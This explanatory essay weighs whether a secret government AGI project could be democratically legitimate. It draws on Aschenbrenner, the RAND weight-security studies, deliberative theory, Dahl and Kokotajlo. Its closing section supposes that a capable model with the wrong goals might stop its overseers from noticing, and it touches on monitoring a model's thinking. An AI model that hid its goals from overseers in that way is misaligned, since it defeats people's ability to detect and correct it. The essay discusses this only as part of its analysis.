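# Whether a secret national AGI project can be democratically legitimate

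## What is proposed, and what secrecy and legitimacy mean here

A national AGI project is a single programme, owned or directed by one government, to build and control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Private companies now lead this work, but since 2024 a US commission and several writers have proposed that the American government take over some or all of it. Such a project would almost certainly keep much of its work secret, if only because a rival who copied its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, would have the model. Its decisions could still affect the work and safety of nearly everyone, at home and abroad. The question is whether a few officials could have a democratic right to make those decisions while most of the people affected had no way of knowing what the officials were deciding.

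### The proposals

The best-known proposal is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024). Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security, and all twelve members voted for the 2024 report. They recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and would fund them. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the top priority in a system that obliges suppliers to fill certain defence orders before all others.

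The recommendation is short and does not cover secrecy, who would own the finished system or who would decide on its use. Its two measures look more like a very large procurement programme than a state laboratory. The idea of secrecy comes from the comparison with the wartime Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb without the public's knowledge.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) take the Manhattan Project comparison literally and object to it. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They also want a national programme, but one modelled on the Apollo moon landings, which a civilian agency ran in public. They estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output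 a year, or some $100 billion at today's scale, so Apollo operated on a similar scale despite being public. They want the government to protect expensive models from theft, but they object to how much else the Manhattan model would hide and how few people it would put in charge.

In 2026 the argument turned to existing AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a 30 October column for the news site Zeteo, the national security journalist Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country could not leave in the hands of oligarchs. After readers took him to be proposing a bailout, he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing. He sees nationalization as a matter of sovereignty and would carry it out using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national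 defence. In August, the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders had made a more conditional case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). They hoped that public ownership could align the models to democratic values instead of profit.

Ackerman complains that most people cannot see inside the AI companies, and so cannot tell whether their warnings are sincere or a sales pitch. The complaint is fair, but a classified government project would not solve this problem. Voters can remove a government, unlike a company's board, but they would be judging it on a programme they could see no better than they can see the companies now, and perhaps less well, since disclosing classified information can be a crime.

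In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects both "hard" nationalisation, which is outright ownership, and a "soft" kind made up of equity stakes and profit-sharing. The institute favours free markets, and Thierer was responding partly to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the government to own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that senior officials had talked to OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or a cut of profits. He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, and that the review and licensing that came with public control would protect incumbents and invite cronyism. These objections are to political control of an industry, so they would also apply to a fully transparent project.

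People in and around the government disagree about nationalisation, and not along party lines. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reported that David Sacks, until recently President Trump's chief adviser on AI, had warned against nationalisation, while Trump hinted that he liked the idea of public stakes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested in March that it might be better "if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He added, as Futurism reported, that nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current path. A government that only held shares would not be running a national AGI project in the sense used above. Hard nationalisation could produce such a project, and so could the Commission's programme if the government directed the work it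 paid for.

### What the US government has set up

Two federal initiatives could be mistaken for such a project because of their names. President Trump launched the older one, the Genesis Mission, on 24 November 2025. The government's web page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as an effort to apply AI to science, joining 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The first year's cohort had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The Mission may keep other matters secret, but its existence and the disputes over its funding are public. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) wrote that its director, Darío Gil, had pushed back on reports that his office was diverting research funds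 to the Mission. Three days later, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Gil had been pressing Congress for more money for months.

Among AI researchers, "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability. In Washington, "Super Intelligence" has been the new term for artificial intelligence since 29 September 2026, when Trump signed an order making the change, summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. A federal website's declaration that America is in a race for Super Intelligence is therefore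 not a commitment to build AGI.

The second initiative is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force for coordinating federal AI policy that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, lists its leaders: Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, first reported that the Force had also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure,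 biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that no new laws or rules came up at that first meeting, though the Pentagon's member is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government of breaches and hacks. All of this concerns models that companies build. The choice of chairman brings AI policy closer to the secret parts of the state. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that an intelligence chief would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The government also runs a classified review of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

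Neither the Genesis Mission nor the Super Intelligence Force is an announced government project to build AGI. As far as the public record shows, a national AGI project is still a proposal, though the record would not include a project whose existence was secret.

### Secrecy, and its four layers

Governments classify information by legally marking it so that only approved people may see it. In the United States the rules come mainly from presidential orders. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. They apply to information whose release could do, respectively, damage, serious damage or "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. To see any of it, a person needs a clearance, which is official permission granted after a background check, and a "need to know", meaning that their work requires that particular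 information. Agencies divide the most sensitive information into compartments, each with its own list of people admitted. An engineer on a national AGI project might hold a Top Secret clearance and know exactly how the project trains its model, but never learn of an accident in another compartment. The government also classifies the existence of some programmes.

"Secrecy" can therefore cover quite different things. An AGI project has four layers that it might hide:

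1. Its technical secrets, such as the model weights, the training methods and the defences of the data centres.
2. Its capabilities and accidents. The model may have learned to break the encryption that banks rely on, or a copy may have escaped from a test network onto outside machines.
3. Its existence and budget: that the government is building AGI at all, and is spending, say, $100 billion a year on it.
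4. Its aims, rules and decisions. These include whose orders the model obeys, what it must refuse to do, which tests it has to pass before anyone uses it, and a decision to use it against another country.

Much of the disagreement about a secret project comes from people talking about different layers of secrecy. Hardly anyone wants the model's weights published, but defenders of secrecy have rarely explained why an adversary would gain much from reading a rule that two officials must approve any change to the model's instructions. A government could publish that rule while keeping the weights secret, and it could acknowledge the project while hiding what the model can do. The Commission's proposal would presumably begin with a vote in Congress, which would put at least the programme's existence on the public record, though Congress can also approve money in classified parts of a budget.

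However, the layers cannot be fully separated, because disclosing the others can reveal technical secrets. An honest account of an accident may show a rival what the model can do. A budget reveals the scale of the computing, from which a competent foreign analyst can guess at the rest. Even a rule can be revealing if it forbids something that nobody outside knew was possible. Someone who at first wants to protect only the technical secrets can therefore reasonably come to want the other three layers closed as well. Much of the dispute is about how far that reasoning is sound.

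### Legitimacy

The word "legitimate" has two meanings that are easily confused. Normative legitimacy is the right to decide for others, whether or not they accept it. Perceived legitimacy is being accepted as having that right. A government might lawfully and fairly authorise an AGI project that the public distrusts. It might also run one that the public accepts because it has heard only good news about it. Secrecy makes the second case a real concern, because acceptance is weak evidence of a right to decide when people do not know what they are accepting.

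Chessen and Martell use both meanings. They are describing perceived legitimacy when they warn that nuclear power lost the public's trust, and slowed down as a result, even though they count only 11 deaths from it in the United States in 70 years. Better publicity might in principle restore that trust. Their claim that democracy depends on spreading power out, and that secret, centralised development would concentrate it in a few hands, is normative, so publicity would not answer it.

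Political scientists also ask where legitimacy comes from. Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two sources. Input legitimacy comes from the people governing themselves, through elections and other ways of making their preferences count. Output legitimacy comes from those in power solving problems that the people need solved. Scharpf had the European Union in mind, where officials at some distance from voters make many decisions and can defend them by their results. In a 2013 article on the EU, Vivien Schmidt added a third source, throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the decision-makers are competent and accountable, and whether outsiders can see the process and be heard in it. Schmidt argued that good results can partly make up for thin participation, and vice versa, but that a good process cannot make up for a lack of either, while a corrupt or biased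 process can undermine both.

The harm secrecy does to legitimacy depends on which of the four layers is hidden. Voters cannot authorise a project they have never heard of, so hiding its existence undermines input legitimacy. Hiding its rules and decisions undermines throughput legitimacy. If the project hides its capabilities and accidents, nobody outside can tell whether the results are good, and any defence based on output legitimacy depends on trusting the project's own account. Technical secrets do the least harm to legitimacy, although outside experts who cannot examine the model will have trouble checking the project's claims about it.

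There are four competing positions. The first is that security requires secrecy, and that a government that let a rival steal AGI would have failed the people it answers to. The second is that the public must deliberate before anyone commits the country to such a project. The third is that a democracy may keep secrets so long as it decides in public what kinds of thing it will keep secret and under what rules. The fourth is that independent experts should make the decisions under a public mandate, much as central banks set interest rates. These positions differ partly on principle, including whether a few legislators with security clearances can consent on behalf of everyone else, whether one country's institutions can decide for people outside it, and whether approval still counts when it comes after the decision. They also differ on questions that depend more on evidence, such as whether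 officials keep secrecy within the reasons they give for it and, if they don't, whether leaks are an acceptable check or do more harm than the excess secrecy. Other such questions are what the public says it wants and whether ordinary citizens can deliberate usefully without the classified details.

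## The case that security requires secrecy

The fullest argument for a secret national AGI project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In *The Project* (2024), the essay most directly about government control, he predicted that Washington would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Its core researchers would work from a SCIF, a secure facility for handling the most sensitive classified information. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture, a smoother process than outright nationalisation. The venture would deal with the Defense Department much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does.

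### Why a government, and why in secret

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from military power. He thinks AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, because AI systems would take over AI research and speed it up enormously. The first country to reach superintelligence could design weapons and countermeasures so quickly that a lead of months might decide a war. He expects the entire US arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s. If he is right, controlling such a system would be more like controlling a nuclear arsenal than a software product.

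But a thief could copy this arsenal. In a companion essay, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner names two things worth stealing: the finished model's weights and what he calls algorithmic secrets, the technical breakthroughs needed to build the model. In 2024, he thought the secrets were the more urgent problem, because companies were already making the discoveries that AGI would depend on. He estimated that they could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and many were simple enough to pass on in a short conversation.

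He doubts that any company could hold out against a large state that made the theft its top priority. Russian hackers had stolen executives' emails even from Microsoft. A security expert, whom he does not name, told him that China would probably still get the weights after a private crash programme, and that only something like a government project could bring the odds below 10%. That is one person's guess, but the reasons for it are easy to follow. A government can vet staff intensively, threaten them with prison for leaking, guard the data centres and draw on the National Security Agency's knowledge of how states attack. Aschenbrenner would add constant monitoring, less freedom to leave, data centres with no internet connection and strict separation between teams.

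He also thinks secrecy would make AGI safer. A country one or two years ahead could stop for six months if tests of its model looked worrying, but a country only a month or two ahead would be under enormous pressure to carry on. Anyone who stole the model could also run it without the project's precautions. So even someone who worries more about accidents than about China has a reason to want the weights kept secure.

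Aschenbrenner's main claim is that the government will step in whether people like it or not, which he describes as a prediction, not a recommendation. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply from July 2024, objects that such predictions help create the dangerous world they describe. A prediction cannot show that a project would be legitimate unless we also assume that people want their government above all to protect them from attack, and would want it to keep whatever secrets that takes. This is a claim to output legitimacy, and it justifies only the secrets that do protect people.

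Aschenbrenner wants to protect the project's technical secrets, but he seems content for the public to know that the project exists and roughly what it costs. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and writes that "We probably shouldn't repeat that here". He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, and expects Congress to approve trillions of dollars for chips and power.

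### What is known about the threat

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the usual yardstick for protecting weights, draws on interviews with 32 experts and describes five levels of security. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, the kind they can carry out more than a hundred times a year. Level 5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. It would require a completely isolated network for storing the weights, eight independent layers of defence, and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information.

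RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. The experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the pessimists are right, a government project could not keep its weights safe either, and the public would get little in return for accepting the secrecy. The US government has failed to protect secrets before, when Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project and later when hackers took 22 million security clearance files.

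The leading companies are still far from level 5. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who placed both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarised the same report as placing them below level 3. On either account, they could not reliably keep out a skilled government team. The companies know they are targets, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had been recruiting former intelligence staff.

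Technical methods are even harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a second RAND study, draws on consultations with 20 experts and identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain them. Methods are found in code, documents and people's heads, and some important ones could leak through an overheard phone call. Unlike stolen weights, which a thief can use at once, a stolen method is useful only to someone with the computers and engineers to apply it, but it can then improve every model they build. The researchers' main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that few people know a complete method. At the top two security levels, this could mean isolated buildings, limits on travel and communication, and perhaps government help. The researchers take no position on which methods deserve such protection, and note that sharing some might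 do more good than harm.

Compartmentalisation harms legitimacy as well as productivity, because if few people inside the project can see all of it, few can notice that it is going wrong. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* also argues that state-proof security would slow safety research a lot. Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows work down, but argues that a country well ahead does better to keep 90 percent of its speed than to let its rivals steal the whole lead. That is a reasonable answer about the race, but a weaker one about safety, because safety researchers would lose time just when they most needed it.

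In July 2026 former officials testified to the House Intelligence Committee about spying on AI companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, who said that anyone in China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, partly because the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away. The witnesses wanted the intelligence agencies to put more into protecting the companies, which is a much smaller step than a national AGI project and would leave the companies in private hands.

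The best-documented copying so far was done by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers and does not require stealing weights. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. Guarding the weights cannot prevent distillation as long as outsiders can query the model. A government project could prevent it by letting no outsider use the model, but the public would then lose its most direct way of learning what the model can do. The argument for protecting technical secrets would then start to extend to keeping the model's capabilities secret too.

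There is strong evidence that companies cannot currently stop a determined state. There is much weaker evidence that the government has to run the project itself rather than help companies defend themselves.

### Knowledge that is dangerous in itself

Some information is dangerous whoever has it. Aschenbrenner gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1940 pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. Fermi thought the idea absurd but gave in. A few months later, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg wrongly concluded from his own measurements that graphite would not work, and the Germans pursued heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner believes this doomed the German bomb. Historians are less sure, since another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities had spoiled Bothe's result, and the army seems to have decided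 that pure enough graphite would cost too much. Still, Fermi's paper would have shown the Germans that purifying graphite was worthwhile.

A current example comes from cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. The case for silence is that attackers could use published details straight away, while defenders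 would need months or years to replace their software.

The silence also did harm. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office had said that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even security experts struggled to judge the danger and cryptocurrency prices plunged. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) warned that panic could push organisations into a rushed upgrade that took important systems down.

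People also began trying to work out the secret. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which are in common use. Whether or not he is right, his attempt supports the advocates of wider secrecy on one point: it is hard to warn the public without hinting to attackers where to look.

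Soghoian's larger complaint is about who decides whether to disclose these weaknesses, and he wants people from outside the national security agencies to take part. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and only people with access to classified information can say whether it already knew of the weaknesses. If it did, and kept quiet so that it could exploit them, everyone else lost years in which they could have upgraded calmly. A government running a national AGI project would face the same temptation, because it might prefer to exploit a flaw in foreign encryption than to see it fixed.

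The argument from dangerous knowledge justifies hiding some of what a model can do, at least for a while. But the companies and the government still told the public that the weaknesses existed, roughly how urgent they were and how to respond. The reason for withholding the rest will weaken as systems are upgraded. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which, if correct, means that secrecy can only delay those discoveries.

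### The alternative may be secret companies

Another argument for a government project is that private companies already keep powerful AI secret. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models so powerful that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. According to Faisal's summary, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training stronger models altogether. If the companies choose internal use, two private firms will have the world's most capable AI to themselves, and outsiders will know about it mainly through rumour.

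On this view, the public must choose between secrecy run by companies and secrecy run by a government, and should prefer the government because it can vote it out. Aschenbrenner says the radical proposal would be to let company chiefs wield military power and hope they are benevolent. Courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. He writes that AI companies' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably referring to the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

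Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) reaches a similar judgement by considering whom the AI would obey. Whoever builds AGI has to decide this, and a company would probably choose its chief executive or a board that answers to the largest shareholders. Governments, the note argues, have "far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power". Forethought says the note is work in progress and not an all-things-considered case.

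The same note gives a good reason to hesitate before moving AGI from a company to a single government. The government has a better claim to rule, but the move would remove the strongest check on AGI's owner. A company is the least likely builder to end up ruling everyone, because its own government can watch it and, if necessary, seize control. Nobody at home has that power over a government project, so only other countries might be able to restrain it. Forethought therefore prefers a project run by several democracies.

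The comparison also leaves out regulation, which could force companies to disclose more without taking them over. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow once AI began improving itself within months. He may be right about that period, but that is a poor reason not to require disclosure earlier. The public knows about the companies' internal models largely because employees talked to a reporter, whereas staff on a classified project could go to prison for doing the same. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes partial substitutes, including required reports when a model shows worrying capabilities, formal channels for dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers. These could warn someone with the power to act, but they would not necessarily inform voters.

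So the comparison is an argument about who should own AGI. Even if officials have a better claim than executives to control it, that gives them no reason to keep more secret than executives do.

### Visible data centres and worried rivals

An AGI project would need data centres far too large to hide, unlike the Manhattan Project's laboratory in the New Mexico desert. Aschenbrenner imagines a trillion-dollar cluster and hundreds of millions of chips. Foreign governments with satellites would see the buildings and power lines going up. If a government tried to conceal the project's existence, it would probably deceive its own voters for longer than it deceived China.

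In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that a Manhattan Project for AI "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*). They instead expected rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance, and thought the threat of sabotage could deter such bids, much as the fear of retaliation deters nuclear war. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and recommended transparency and international cooperation over a race.

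Supporters of secrecy can rightly reply that if rivals may attack the project, it needs more guards, better-vetted staff and more isolated networks. But a rival deciding whether to attack will also want to know what the project is for, and may assume the worst if it cannot find out. Aschenbrenner's own diplomatic plan depends on rivals knowing the project's purpose. He would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects. They would have little reason to accept without some way of checking the promise.

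A government could show its rules to foreign governments in private. Aschenbrenner's model for cooperation among allies is the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact between Roosevelt and Churchill on nuclear weapons. But a government that has shown its rules to China can hardly claim to be hiding them from its own citizens so that China won't learn them.

### From guarding the weights to hiding the decisions

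The arguments for secrecy so far give little reason to hide the fourth layer, which consists of the project's aims, rules and decisions. The American government already keeps the designs of its nuclear warheads secret while making public the rule that the president can order a launch.

The best reply is that events may move too fast for public debate. Aschenbrenner imagines a year in which the situation changes every week. Safety test results look ambiguous, and officials must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A public debate would tell China about the tests, the possible delay and what American spies had learned. The officials would have good reason to keep their decision secret at the time, but less reason ten years later. They would have hardly any reason to hide a general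 rule about who may make such decisions and what they must consider.

Publishing some rules would help an enemy. If the project published the exact test result at which it had to stop, a rival might try to fake that result to stall the project. The government could still say that a limit exists, who set it and who can change it. Valsorda's reading of the NSA guidance also illustrates the worry that disclosing one layer can expose another. This is a good reason to be careful about details, but it has no obvious stopping point, so officials would have to decide how far to take it. American classification has tended to grow.

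How much a government needs to hide also depends on how much adaptation AGI needs before it is useful as a weapon. Most military technology comes from an industry that works largely in the open and keeps only the last steps secret. Boeing, for example, built bombers for the air force and used what it learned to build airliners. If AGI needs a lot of adaptation, the military could keep that work secret and leave much of the rest open. Aschenbrenner expects a copied model to be dangerous with almost no adaptation, and the cryptography findings support his view, since they came from AI companies testing their own unreleased models. That strengthens the case for guarding the weights and delaying news of some capabilities, but it does not give officials a reason to hide whose orders the model follows.

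## The case that the public must deliberate first

Aschenbrenner would tell the public that the project existed and ask Congress to pay for it. Deliberative democrats think a government owes people more, because a decision binds them only if those who made it gave reasons for it and others had a real chance to dispute those reasons. A project that keeps its reasons secret fails this test even if its decisions turn out well.

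### Giving reasons

The philosopher Joshua Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, gave the best-known formula for this view, that an outcome is legitimate if and only if it could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals". By "free" he meant that no prior authority fixes the result. "Reasoned" means that proposals succeed or fail on the arguments for them, not on who has more power. Equals can each put a question on the agenda, propose an answer and criticise other people's answers. Cohen did not expect everyone to agree. When people disagree, they vote, but the losers have at least heard reasons addressed to them.

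Bernard Manin, a French political theorist, had reached a similar view in *On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation* (1987). He argued that most people have no settled opinion on a new question and form one by hearing arguments. A vote held before they heard those arguments would therefore record few settled opinions. In a later essay, Manin added that people need to hear the case against a decision as well as the case for it, both to understand the choice and because debating it shows respect for the minority.

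Jürgen Habermas, in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), set a wider standard, under which a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. A large country cannot hold such a discussion in one room, so in his account parliaments and courts make the binding decisions, while citizens raise problems and test the official answers through newspapers, associations and everyday argument. The decisions are legitimate as long as parliaments and courts remain open to what people outside them say.

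These accounts share some premises. Citizens are equals, so none of them has a natural right to give the others orders. They disagree and will continue to. Those on the losing side have reason to accept a decision only if they could examine the reasons for it and they or their representatives had a chance to change the outcome. Nobody can be sure how a debate would have ended if it was never held.

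The damage to public deliberation also depends on which part of the project is secret. If a government hides the rules, officials can justify them only to one another. If it hides what the AI can do, people can still discuss the rules, but without knowing what the rules have to control.

Officials might defend the project by pointing to the word "could" in Cohen's formula and arguing that reasonable people could have agreed to their decision, had they known the facts. But the officials would be guessing at the result of a discussion they prevented, and they have an interest in the answer.

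Governments often give public reasons for security decisions. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson use the Iraq war as an example in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (2004). From October 2002, the Bush administration argued for war, first to Congress and later to the United Nations, on the grounds that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction or could soon have them. Because the claim was public, people could hold it against the administration when no such weapons turned up. But they had no good way to check it beforehand, because the public version of the main intelligence assessment left out many of the doubts and dissents in the classified version.

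### Dahl against the guardians

Someone might accept all this for taxes and schools but still want to leave weapons to people who understand them. The political scientist Robert Dahl addressed that exception in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*. He used "guardianship" to mean rule by a specially qualified minority, an idea he found in Plato and Confucius, and he thought no policy area offered a stronger case for it than nuclear weapons. To deserve their power, guardians would have to know what is right, know how the world works, and want the public good more than their own.

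Dahl's first doubt was about the moral knowledge of nuclear strategists, who had to decide which targets a country may attack and whether surrender could ever be better than fighting on. He saw no reason to think they were better at judging these questions than other people, and suspected that their training might even dull their moral sense.

Dahl also imagined a choice between two strategies. The first has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, almost every American dies. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill only about a quarter of Americans. Experts might help estimate the odds, but expertise cannot settle which gamble to take. Dahl cited experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people changed their choice between two ways of fighting an epidemic when the same outcomes were worded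 differently, and that sophisticated subjects did so as often as naive ones.

Experts know more about technical matters, but usually within a narrow field. In the 1970s the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each of many missiles. Critics relying on little more than common sense warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By the time of Dahl's lecture the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads.

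Dahl did not object to delegation itself. Voters who delegate authority can take it back, whereas people under guardians can recover it only by revolution. He accepted that the few American officials in charge of nuclear weapons were subject to some political control. But delegation can turn into guardianship without anyone announcing it. Someone who delegates blindly, and never learns what her delegates did, still has the right to dismiss them but cannot know when to use it. This problem had troubled Dahl for decades. Arms Control Wonk (2016), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes his 1953 judgement that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy".

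Later writers have applied Dahl's argument mainly to nuclear weapons. Kennette Benedict, in a passage in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy*, uses it to argue that leaving policy to officials conflicts with political equality. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* argues for bringing nuclear policy back under democratic control. It gives the example of French testing in Polynesia, where secrecy made it easier for unaccountable officials to expose thousands of civilians to radiation.

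In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko rejects Dahl's reasoning, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people will always have more of than others. That is probably true, but somebody still has to identify those people, and the public can hardly judge officials by their record if it is secret.

### Kokotajlo on training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group, made the most detailed case against secrecy in AGI development itself, in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected them to lengthen that gap as they neared AGI, because publicity might cause a backlash, spur on competitors or get the project shut down. During the gap, he expected them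 to use the unannounced system to automate their own research and quickly build stronger systems. OpenAI and Anthropic employees described unreleased models to Mills, which suggests that the gap exists but doesn't show how long it is.

The project Kokotajlo has in mind belongs to a company but involves the White House, so it resembles the joint venture that Aschenbrenner predicted. Kokotajlo thinks even company leaders with bad intentions would want the president on their side, because a president who was already involved would probably see a whistleblower as a traitor, while one who hadn't been told about the project might respond by closing it. A few dozen people would assess whether the AI was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously.

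Kokotajlo lists some of the questions this group would face. May the company use the AI to win lawsuits, or to find out which employees are leaking? Should the AI always follow its official instructions, or should it alert the public if its owners become corrupt? If the government and the company disagree, whose side should it take? Is it worth accepting a slower and weaker system to monitor its thinking? Engineers can say how much slower and weaker a monitored system would be, but most of these questions are about who should have power over whom.

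The atomic bomb raised such a question. In 1942 physicists worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's scientific leaders, recalled thinking that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance, according to Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*. The physicists calculated that the test was safe, and they were right. But the people whose lives were at stake did not know that the physicists had considered this risk, or how small it had to be for them to accept it.

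Leo Szilard had pressed Fermi to keep his graphite results secret, but in 1945 secrecy worked against him. He and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan until the United States had published detailed terms of surrender. The petition seems never to have reached Truman, and the government kept it classified for years after the war.

Kokotajlo also thinks that secrecy would make the AI less safe, which is the opposite of Aschenbrenner's view. He notes that SpaceX's new rockets still blow up even though the company has well-tested physics and detailed simulations. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will pick up in training, and no reliable way to check afterwards. Engineers can see when a rocket explodes and fix the problem, but a sufficiently capable model with the wrong goals might stop anyone from noticing. He thinks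 a secret project would most likely produce a superhuman system that its overseers wrongly believe is safe.

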